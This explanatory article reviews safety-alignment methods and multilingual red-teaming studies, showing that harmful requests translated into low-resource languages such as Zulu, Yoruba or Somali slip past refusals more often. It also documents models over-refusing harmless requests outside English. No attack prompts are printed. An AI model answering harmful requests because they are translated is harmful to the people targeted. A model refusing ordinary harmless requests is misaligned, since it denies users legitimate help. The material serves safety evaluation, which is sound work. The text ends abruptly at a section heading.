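# Safety alignment without large preference datasets: low-resource languages and small developers

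## How models learn to refuse, and what small developers lack

Safety alignment is the part of a language model's training that leads it to refuse harmful requests, such as help with fraud, while still answering ordinary ones. Large AI companies use example answers and human judgements for this training, most of them in English. Such data barely exists for nearly all of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Small developers, who build on models that others have released, seldom have it either.

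In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This does not teach it to refuse. If asked how to forge a prescription, the model produces whatever would plausibly follow on a web page, which may be an answer, another question or a forum argument.

### From text predictor to assistant

Researchers at OpenAI developed the standard remedy. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and further trained GPT-3 in three steps.

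The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 13,000 prompts. SFT raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the written answer. In safety work, the example answer to a harmful request is a refusal.

SFT contains only good answers, so it gives no direct signal about bad ones. In the second step the contractors therefore ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. A ranking breaks down into preference pairs: one prompt with two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). With rankings for 33,000 prompts, the team trained a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score r. The usual assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to human choices:

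P(people prefer the chosen answer) = σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting far from the SFT model, because the scores are reliable only for text like what the contractors saw.

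Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this training mostly instils the preferences of their labellers and researchers. Their prompts were also mostly in English. Yet the finished model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, which were very rare in its fine-tuning data. This was an early sign of cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour trained in one language appears in another. Much of what small developers can hope to achieve depends on whether refusal also transfers.

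### One preference pair through DPO

Reinforcement learning is awkward for a small team, since it involves training several models and generating text throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rests on a known result. For any reward r, the model that earns the most reward under the drift penalty has an exact form:

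π*(answer | prompt) = π₀(answer | prompt) · exp(r / β) / Z(prompt)

Here π₀ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But the formula can be turned round to express the reward through the model:

r = β · log( π* / π₀ ) + β · log Z(prompt)

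The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. What is left is a loss, the quantity that training makes small, written entirely in probabilities that the developer can compute:

loss = −log σ( β · (a − b) )

a = log π(chosen | prompt) − log π₀(chosen | prompt)

b = log π(rejected | prompt) − log π₀(rejected | prompt)

Here, a is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since the start of training, and b is the corresponding change for the rejected answer. The full loss is the average over all pairs.

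In this example, the prompt asks for a fraudulent email, the chosen answer is a refusal, and the rejected answer is the email. The numbers below are invented, and β is 0.1, a common setting. The log-probability of a whole answer is a sum over many tokens, so values like −40 are normal.

| Stage | Log-probability of refusal | Log-probability of harmful answer | a | b | β(a − b) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
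| Start | −40 | −30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Early | −38 | −33 | 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Later | −32 | −42 | 8 | −12 | 2.0 | 0.127 |

At the start, the harmful answer is about 22,000 times as probable as the refusal (e to the power 10). By the second row, the loss has dropped by almost a third, but the harmful answer is still about 150 times as probable. The refusal becomes more probable only in the third row. DPO measures movement away from the reference model, so a falling loss doesn't prove that the model now refuses, and someone has to test its answers.

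The size of each training step is also proportional to σ(−β(a − b)), which falls from 0.50 to 0.38 to 0.12 in this example, so pairs that the model already orders correctly count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

DPO is still widely used. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) uses it with RefusEU, a dataset of more than 4,000 preference pairs in each of 12 European languages. In RefusEU, the preferred answer to an unsafe prompt is always a refusal. The DPO loss doesn't refer to language, so an English pair changes the probabilities of English answers and affects answers to Latvian prompts only through the weights the two languages share.

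### LoRA, open weights and inherited refusals

Training every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left the original weights fixed and trained a small addition to them. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀, LoRA computes

h = W₀x + BAx

and trains only B and A. These are thin matrices: if W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with r (the rank) far smaller than either. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 32, that means 262,144 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million, or about 1.6%. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4 the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

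This makes the training itself cheap. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 maths examples with LoRA took about an hour. The graphics processor cost about $1.75 an hour to rent.

Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. A developer who starts from the chat version rather than the pretrained one also gets the refusals that Meta trained into it. LoRA preserves these exactly at first, because B starts at zero and the addition has no effect until training begins. Further fine-tuning can then weaken the refusals, even when the new data is harmless. The refusals are also uneven across languages before any further fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B, Krasnodębska and colleagues measured an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer) of 2.0% in six high-resource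 languages and 18.5% in six that they class as low-resource.

A developer who inherits these refusals can rarely study how the model learned them. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since revised), as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### Two yardsticks for "low-resource"

A low-resource language has little digital text or few language tools. Researchers set different thresholds for what counts as low-resource, and two measures are common.

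One measure is the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining. A typical threshold is 0.1%, or about 2.2 million of the 2.16 billion pages in the October 2026 archive. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 language codes below that threshold in an earlier 2026 crawl. The speaker total in its title is approximate, and the page counts depend on software that guesses each page's main language. By contrast, English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, as Daniel Gerszon Mahler reports in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026).

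The other measure comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It groups languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data they have, counting labelled datasets in two large research catalogues and using the number of Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for unlabelled text.

| Class | Languages | Speakers | Data available | Examples |
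|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | 222 | 1.0 billion | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | 19 | 300 million | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao |
| 3 | 28 | 1.1 billion | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Very much text, fair labelled data | Russian, Korean |
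| 5 | 7 | 2.5 billion | Plenty of both | English, Spanish |

A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its class. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists both for the languages it studies. Tajik has 8.4 million native speakers and is in class 1, while Belarusian has 5.1 million and is in class 3. Yoruba has 47 million and is in class 2, while Polish has 40 million and is in class 4. The classes reflect how much effort researchers, governments and companies have put into a language.

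Both measures have weaknesses. The Joshi classes date from 2020 and count each dataset as one unit, whatever its size. A language's share of the web doesn't measure how much labelled data it has, which is what safety training needs. Researchers also use the label "low-resource" inconsistently. Krasnodębska and colleagues apply it to Polish, which is one step from the top of the Joshi scale. A result for "low-resource languages" may therefore concern Polish or Tajik, whose situations are very different.

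### How little safety data there is

For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from the main language processing conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, then excluded the 28% that did not concern safety. For 2024, they counted 118 English-only papers and 35 others. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which also covered about 30 other languages. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

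Yong and colleagues describe the gap as widening, and in absolute numbers it grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. But English-only work's share of the total has hardly changed lately, at 76% in 2023 and 77% in 2024. The sample probably understates that share for the field as a whole, since the authors picked these venues as the most linguistically diverse.

Open safety datasets are also mostly in English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 of them and found that 113 were only in English. Ten were only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each. The remaining 16 combined English with other languages. One of those 16 covers 106 languages, but it was machine-translated from English. The other 143 datasets together cover 31 languages.

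Of the 144 datasets, 112 exist for evaluation, and only six consist of good example conversations made specifically for training. A small team can often find a test that its model fails, but then find no data to train on. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and lists the lack of native-language preference data among the main causes of weak safety in these languages.

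### What human labels cost

Few prices have been published, and they do not measure quite the same thing. The best-documented safety example is red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers so that its developer can train against them. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 such attacks at Anthropic. Paying the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 an attack. Engineering time and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

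Choosing between two finished answers is quicker than writing one. Annotation for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, cost $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. Fewer than 20 annotators worked on it over about nine months.

At those rates, 4,000 human-labelled pairs, roughly what RefusEU has for each language, would cost $400 to $2,800 in labour. At the red-teaming rate they would cost about $6,000. A funded project could afford this for one language, but the cost soon becomes too high for a dozen languages, or for the repeated rounds of collection that large developers run as their models change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of serious collection at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. None of these prices includes finding and training annotators who speak Tajik or Yoruba.

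Machine-made pairs are far cheaper. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used open models to generate and label pairs for one to two cents each, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human-labelled pair. At every budget where they tried both, the synthetic data did at least as well. They tested general helpfulness and summarization but not safety, where gaps in what the generator covers could do more damage.

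### Who the small developers are

Public and national projects build or adapt models for their country's own language. NASK, the Polish national research institute behind RefusEU, is one public body working on safety. A project that pretrains its own model inherits no refusal behavior, so it must find or make all of its safety data.

University groups usually have more knowledge of the language but less access to hardware, and some have little of either. Ivanova, the sole author of her paper at LMU Munich, ran all her experiments on a single graphics processor. She used her fluent Russian and background in Farsi and Turkish to check machine translations into Tajik and Bashkir. The Lemofouet review has many authors at African institutions, including the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon and Bayero University Kano in Nigeria.

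A company that fine-tunes an open model for customer service in Swahili wants to add product knowledge and a suitable tone, and mainly needs the model to keep refusing harmful requests. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, new teams often skip human preference data altogether and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model.

Individual fine-tuners have the fewest resources: a rented processor, public datasets and an account on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Other people build on the models they upload. Krasnodębska and colleagues started their experiments with modified Llama models from Hugging Face. These models' refusals no longer worked, and the smaller one gave harmful answers to 59% of harmful requests, averaged over the 12 languages.

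## How often models answer harmful requests in low-resource languages

Two 2023 papers showed that OpenAI's models answered harmful requests more often in low-resource languages. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach machine-translated 520 harmful requests. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79% of them in at least one of four low-resource languages and to 53% in Zulu alone, compared with under 1% in English. For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 requests. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 4.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource ones, while GPT-4 did so 3.6% and 10.2% of the time.

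Both models are long out of date. Most of the newer evidence concerns open-weight models.

### Refusal in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) measured refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All three date from 2024, and Aziz and colleagues ran them on a single rented graphics card.

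The researchers sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl pages. Ten have more than 1%, seven have between 0.1% and 1%, and six (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) have less than 0.1%. Each model received the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in every language, translated from English with Google Translate. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's answers, to classify each answer as a refusal or not.

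| Model | Harmful refusal, high-resource | Harmful refusal, medium-resource | Harmful refusal, low-resource | Harmless refusal, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The last column matters because a model that refused every request in Khmer would score 100% on harmful refusal and be useless. The difference between the two refusal rates shows how much refusal depends on whether a request is harmful. It averages about 87 percentage points in the high-resource languages and 34 in the low-resource ones. Speakers of the low-resource languages are worse off in both respects, since the models refuse half as many harmful requests and about nine times as many harmless ones.

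The refusal rate on harmful requests can be misleading on its own. Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, its best result in the six low-resource languages, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones. In Amharic, it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. In both languages, whether a request was harmful made little difference to whether Qwen refused it. Yoruba is an outlier for refusals of harmless requests. Without it, the low-resource average for harmless requests falls to 6.5%, while the average for harmful requests stays at 43.9%.

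The true refusal rates are probably a little lower than the table suggests. Annotators checked 600 answers in the low-resource languages and counted 127 refusals, while the judge counted 146. The translations are also a weak point. Aziz and colleagues translated the prompts back into English and found them close to the originals, but this doesn't show that a Khmer speaker would find the Khmer natural.

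A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may have misunderstood it or produced nonsense, so its answer isn't necessarily harmful. Aziz and colleagues say the models often answer harmful requests in low-resource languages, but refusal rates alone can't establish how often those answers contained anything harmful.

### Somali answers that make no sense

Lemofouet and colleagues found that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than other multilingual regions. Some of the existing tests are the work of one person. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) tested the same three models as Aziz and colleagues, plus Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. Somali is not among Aya's 23 officially supported languages.

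Dahir, a native speaker of Somali, translated 100 harmful requests from two standard English benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each answer as a refusal, harmful or unclear. Unclear answers included those that were off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. Each language had 100 requests, so the counts below are also percentages.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Harmful answer, English | Harmful answer, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
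|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |

Refusal rates fell by 40 to 93 points, but the rate of harmful answers rose by only 12 points for Llama and 10 for Gemma, stayed level for Qwen and fell for Aya. Dahir then reread the 30 Somali answers that had been counted as harmful. Only nine were coherent passages of Somali, all from Gemma.

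The models could barely use Somali. When Dahir gave them 50 harmless Somali requests, Gemma was helpful on 32% of them, Llama and Aya on 2% and Qwen on none. Aya declined 34% of these harmless requests but only 5% of the harmful ones. Much of the lack of refusals therefore comes from the models' poor Somali. This is somewhat reassuring for now, but it may not last. Gemma had the best Somali of the four, and it produced both the most refusals and the only coherent harmful answers. As other models learn Somali, their unclear answers could turn into refusals or into usable harmful answers, and this test can't predict which.

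Dahir did the translation, labelled the harmless set and checked the judge. Dahir agreed with Claude on all 74 answers compared, but this check was not independent. Dahir also ran every model except Aya in a compressed form, which may reduce performance in Somali more than in English. The models may also have seen the well-known English prompts during training, which would inflate the gap.

### Four West African languages

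In *LSR* (Linguistic Safety Robustness), Faruna (2026) tested Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. Faruna describes Igala as losing 55% of English refusal behaviour, but the drop is 55 percentage points, or about 61% of the English rate.

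Each rate is based on 14 prompts, so one answer changes it by about seven percentage points, and the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three answers. Faruna wrote the prompts directly in each language, which avoids the stiffness of machine translation, but no other native speaker reviewed them.

The study's design may also make the gap look larger than it is. The English requests were blunt, while the West African ones were framed as role-play, folklore or historical research. Such framing can weaken refusal in any language, and Faruna reports that it did so in English too. The refusal-counting software also searched mainly for English phrases such as "I can't", so it could record a long refusal written in Yoruba as a harmful answer. Faruna documents one harmful answer in each of the four languages, which shows that the problem exists in Gemini, but the percentages are too uncertain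 to rank the languages.

### Eight open models in up to 60 languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), published by a team at ETH Zurich in October 2026, reports a much larger test that covers newer models. The team ran eight open models on two sets of prompts from MSafeTemp, a collection that language models generated from templates. One set is based on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and covers 60 languages. The other is based on 500 prompts from WildGuardMix, which often place the harmful request inside a long scenario, and covers 44 languages.

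The harmful prompts come in three forms. The original is in English. Translated versions carry the same kind of request into other languages with generic details, and localised versions name real groups, institutions or events from the culture concerned. Harmless prompts with closely matching wording measure over-refusal, which means declining a request that is safe to answer. An LLM judge counted only answers that complied in an unsafe way, so nonsense doesn't raise the attack success rate here. These are the HarmBench results:

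| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, translated | Attack success, localised | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
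| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

Qwen3.5-27B showed almost no gap, with an attack success rate of at most 0.5% for every form of prompt on both HarmBench and WildGuardMix. Its highest rate for a single language on HarmBench was 1.2%, in Zulu. It refused few harmless prompts on HarmBench but 17.0% of those on WildGuardMix. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was about as hard to misuse but refused 31.8% of the harmless prompts on one set and 45.1% on the other.

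Olmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is the clearest example of the risk of testing only in English. It gave no harmful answers to the 200 original English requests, but it gave harmful answers 13.7% of the time after the requests were translated.

Llama-3.3-70B showed the opposite pattern, with harmful prompts succeeding 13.0% of the time in English and 5.3% in translation. Part of this difference comes from rewording, because English prompts generated from the same templates as the translations succeeded only 8.0% of the time. The rate also varied widely by language, with 0.4% in Dutch and 0.5% in Spanish but 14.0% in Bengali, 15.7% in Nepali and 16.0% in Yoruba.

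Translating the prompts lowered Gemma 4's attack success rate on HarmBench but raised it on WildGuardMix, from 0.8% to 3.2%. On WildGuardMix, Llama again did worst in English, and Olmo and the first Apertus models again did worse in translation.

Localised prompts were usually less successful than translated ones at getting harmful answers, with Apertus-8B on HarmBench the main exception, but they exposed different weaknesses. Neuwinger and colleagues compared prompts that had the same wording except for their details, which were either generic or local. Of the failures that occurred with only one of the two versions, about 45% occurred only with the local one.

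Averages also understate what a persistent attacker could do, because an attacker who can try hundreds of versions of a request needs only one to succeed. Each HarmBench request had roughly 870 translated variants. For Olmo, Llama and Apertus-70B, at least one variant succeeded for every request that the model had refused in its original form. Qwen3.5-27B rarely complies on a given attempt, but at least one variant succeeded for 42% of the requests it had originally refused.

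### Apertus and its successor

Apertus is a Swiss model that ETH Zurich helped to build, and its weights, training data and code are all public. Version 1.5 looks much safer than the first 8-billion-parameter version. Its attack success rate on translated HarmBench prompts fell from 10.1% to 1.9%, while over-refusal rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. The results for individual languages are less reassuring:

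| Language | Attack success, Apertus-8B | Attack success, v1.5 | Over-refusal, Apertus-8B | Over-refusal, v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 7.7% | 0.1% | 13.3% | 36.0% |
| Chinese | 8.4% | 0.1% | 12.3% | 41.0% |
| Swahili | 17.8% | 8.4% | 3.6% | 14.1% |
| Zulu | 7.7% | 9.0% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Hausa | 10.1% | 11.1% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Yoruba | 9.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 3.1% |

In German and Chinese, the new version refuses far more prompts of every kind. In Zulu, Hausa and Yoruba, it refuses almost no harmless prompts, and its attack success rate is higher than before. The added caution seems to have barely carried over to these three languages. The attack success rate could also have risen because the model writes the languages better and so gives more usable harmful answers, even if it refuses just as often. These figures can't separate the two explanations. With localised prompts, v1.5 had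 an attack success rate of 38.6% in Hausa and 21.2% in Yoruba, but these rates are based on far fewer prompts, about 170 per language on average.

Nobody has yet checked the study's prompts in these African languages. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers reviewed samples in 11 languages, all European except Chinese. They accepted 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because the prompt still seemed harmful, so the over-refusal figures are probably too high. In Hausa and Yoruba, the quality of both the prompts and the scores depends on language models.

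### What the large laboratories publish

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, says in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that emerging evidence shows safety training can become less effective when people prompt a model in languages other than English.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published results provide little information about the languages most at risk. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and found minimal differences. All seven languages are above the 0.1% threshold in Common Crawl. Most of the models that Aziz and colleagues tested also did fairly well in these languages but failed in Swahili or Amharic. OpenAI reports GPT-5.6's results by type of disallowed content, so they can't be used to compare languages.

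### What depends on the model and what on the language

Models differ widely in how often they answer harmful requests. On HarmBench's Yoruba prompts, the attack success rate ranged from 0.7% for Qwen3.5-27B to 16.8% for Olmo. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, while Llama-3.1-8B refused only 57.0% in Japanese, which has far more text online. Larger models are not always safer, since Apertus-70B did worse than Apertus-8B on translated prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that how developers align a model matters more than its size.

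Newer models may also have smaller gaps, but the available results aren't directly comparable. Qwen2.5-7B refused only 28.8% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, whereas Qwen3.5-27B almost never gave a harmful answer. However, the second model is much larger, and the first figure measures refusals rather than harmful answers. The MSafeTemp panel also leaves out Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Somali, Igbo and Igala. Still, Qwen3.5-27B shows that a large gap isn't inevitable in the languages the panel covers.

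The amount of text in a language predicts failure less well than the tier averages suggest. Olmo's attack success rate was 25.8% in Albanian and 24.4% in Greek but only 7.8% in Amharic, which has far less text than Greek. Olmo may write Amharic too badly to give a harmful answer that the judge would recognise, in which case the low rate is not evidence of safety.

Dahir examined how models break words into tokens as one possible cause. All four models split Somali words into 2.2 to 2.5 tokens on average, compared with about 1.1 for English. Models that split Somali words less did not consistently refuse more often. Gemma split them least and refused most often, which would fit the idea that better handling of the language helps refusal, but Aya split them second least and refused least often.

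A few languages do badly across several models. In all three models that Aziz and colleagues tested, Yoruba was among the two low-resource languages with the smallest difference between how often the model refused harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. Yoruba was also the worst language for both Llama-3.3-70B and Apertus v1.5 on translated HarmBench prompts. Zulu had at least three times the average attack success rate even for Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, the two hardest models to misuse. But Gemma 4 did no worse in Yoruba than in its average language. A developer building a Yoruba assistant therefore has reason to expect problems, but can learn how serious they are only by testing the chosen model in Yoruba on both harmful and harmless requests.

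## Why studies of the gap disagree

An attack success rate depends on the model, but also on how hard the prompts are, how well they were translated, whether the model understood the language and how the judge counted the answers. Studies differ on the last four, so they can find very different gaps for similar models, or gaps in opposite directions.

The counting rule matters most when a model writes a language badly. In Dahir's Somali test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 7 of 100 harmful requests, gave 12 harmful answers and produced 81 unclear ones. Its attack success rate is 12%. The rate would be 93% if every answer except a refusal counted as a failure, and 63% (12 of 19) if the unclear answers were dropped as invalid.

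### When a model doesn't understand the request

*The Language Barrier* (2024) reported that models give more harmful answers and less relevant ones in low-resource languages. The first effect raises the attack success rate, while the second lowers it because an irrelevant answer seldom helps anyone do harm. Which effect is larger depends on how well the model handles the language.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found both effects in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its attack success rate was 12 percentage points higher in Nigerian Pidgin than in English, but 23 points lower in Yoruba. The paper attributes the lower Yoruba rate to poor comprehension. Pidgin takes much of its vocabulary from English, which probably helped the model follow the requests. GPT-4o mini's rate, however, rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Judged by these rates alone,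 Llama would seem safer in Yoruba than in English, and GPT-4o mini less safe.

*IndicSafeEval* (2026) found a similar effect in Punjabi. Attack success rates rose substantially when models had to answer Punjabi prompts in English, so some of the apparent safety in Punjabi may have come from models writing it poorly.

### A method from exam scoring

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to try to separate these causes. Examiners use this method to score tests, estimating both pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the models are the pupils, the harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct.

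The team used MultiJail, a set of 315 requests, each in ten languages, that Deng and colleagues had published in 2023. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four levels of output randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 3,150 prompts ten times, producing 1.9 million answers. Most of the models were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results may not hold for the companies' largest models. The team also tested none of the small open models that Aziz and Dahir tested.

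The formula gives the probability that a configuration answers a prompt safely in a given language:

P(safe) = σ( α · [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

σ is the same S-shaped curve the reward model uses. The first bracket holds the model's ability and the second the difficulty of the task.

| Symbol | Varies with | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model configuration | How safe the model is overall |
| δ | Configuration and language | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) the model is in this language than in English |
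| β | Prompt | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | Language | How much harder the language makes every prompt for every model |
| τ | Prompt and language | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| α | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

For English, the team fixed δ, γ and τ at zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1 and θ − β is 3, so the model gives an unsafe answer in English about 5% of the time. If δ is −0.5 and γ is 0.5 in Swahili, the total falls from 3 to 2 and the unsafe rate rises to 12%. If this prompt also has a τ of 2 in Swahili, the total is zero and the rate is 50%. A far less safe model could reach 50% on the same prompt in English. The first model's developer should look at this prompt in Swahili, while the second's should look at the model's safety training as a whole.

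Many combinations of these numbers would fit the data equally well. If a model gives more unsafe answers in Javanese, for example, the cause could be γ or a small τ on every prompt. To settle this, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also kept τ small for the other prompts unless the data clearly supported a larger value.

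The choice of anchors is a weak point because the team had to pick them from the same data. In simulations with a realistic mix of prompts, between 2.5% and 27% of the chosen anchors varied by language. When half of all prompts were harder in translation and none were easier, this share reached 60%, worse than choosing at random. The split between γ and τ is therefore less certain than the raw counts of unsafe answers.

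The model-wide numbers seem more reliable, because estimates of θ from two halves of the data agreed almost perfectly. Ranking by θ instead of by overall attack success rate moved 43% of the 61 configurations by at least ten places.

### Models that are less safe in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Many of these configurations are the same model at different settings. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe for 6 of 16 models.

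The Grok models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, their safest language. Most of this difference came from the versions that answer without reasoning first, which gave unsafe answers 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The rates for the reasoning versions were 10.0% and 6.8%. DeepSeek's reversal matters much less in practice, since its average unsafe rate over all languages was only about 3%. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the 2023 studies would suggest.

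English was also the least safe language when Zhang and colleagues pooled all 61 configurations. But Grok makes up more than a quarter of the panel and has the highest failure rates, so this average reflects the choice of models more than any effect of English.

To check that the reversal didn't depend on MultiJail, the team repeated the analysis on 53 configurations with prompts from another benchmark, XSafety. Six of XSafety's ten languages were new. English again came last for 22 configurations, but these included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight new GPT ones. The reversal therefore appears on more than one benchmark, but which models show it depends partly on the prompts and languages in the test.

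Open-weight models can show it too, as Llama-3.3-70B did in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the language. They had GPT-4.1 mini label Grok's answers in English, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. About 2% of the answers in the three low-resource languages showed that Grok had failed to understand the language. The share was highest in Javanese, at 4%. Excluding those answers raised the Javanese unsafe rate only from 15.4% to 16.1%, while the English rate stayed at about 22%.

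This check catches answers that are off-topic or in the wrong language, but it treats any answer that engages with the request as a sign that the model understood it. It would therefore miss a model that followed the general topic but misread the harmful part. Still, the contrast with Dahir's Somali results is large. Commercial models that can hold a conversation in Swahili fail in a different way from small open models that can barely write Somali, so results from one group are weak evidence about the other.

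Zhang and colleagues have no confirmed explanation for the reversal. The prompts were written in English and may work best in that language, but then most models should show the same pattern, and they don't. Companies may also have balanced helpfulness and safety differently in training.

Studies also disagree because some models become too cautious outside English instead of too compliant. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two open models on the same translated prompts in 11 languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts about as often in every language, but its over-refusal rate rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A study that measured only attack success would find a gap for Llama and almost none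 for Qwen.

### What translation errors explain

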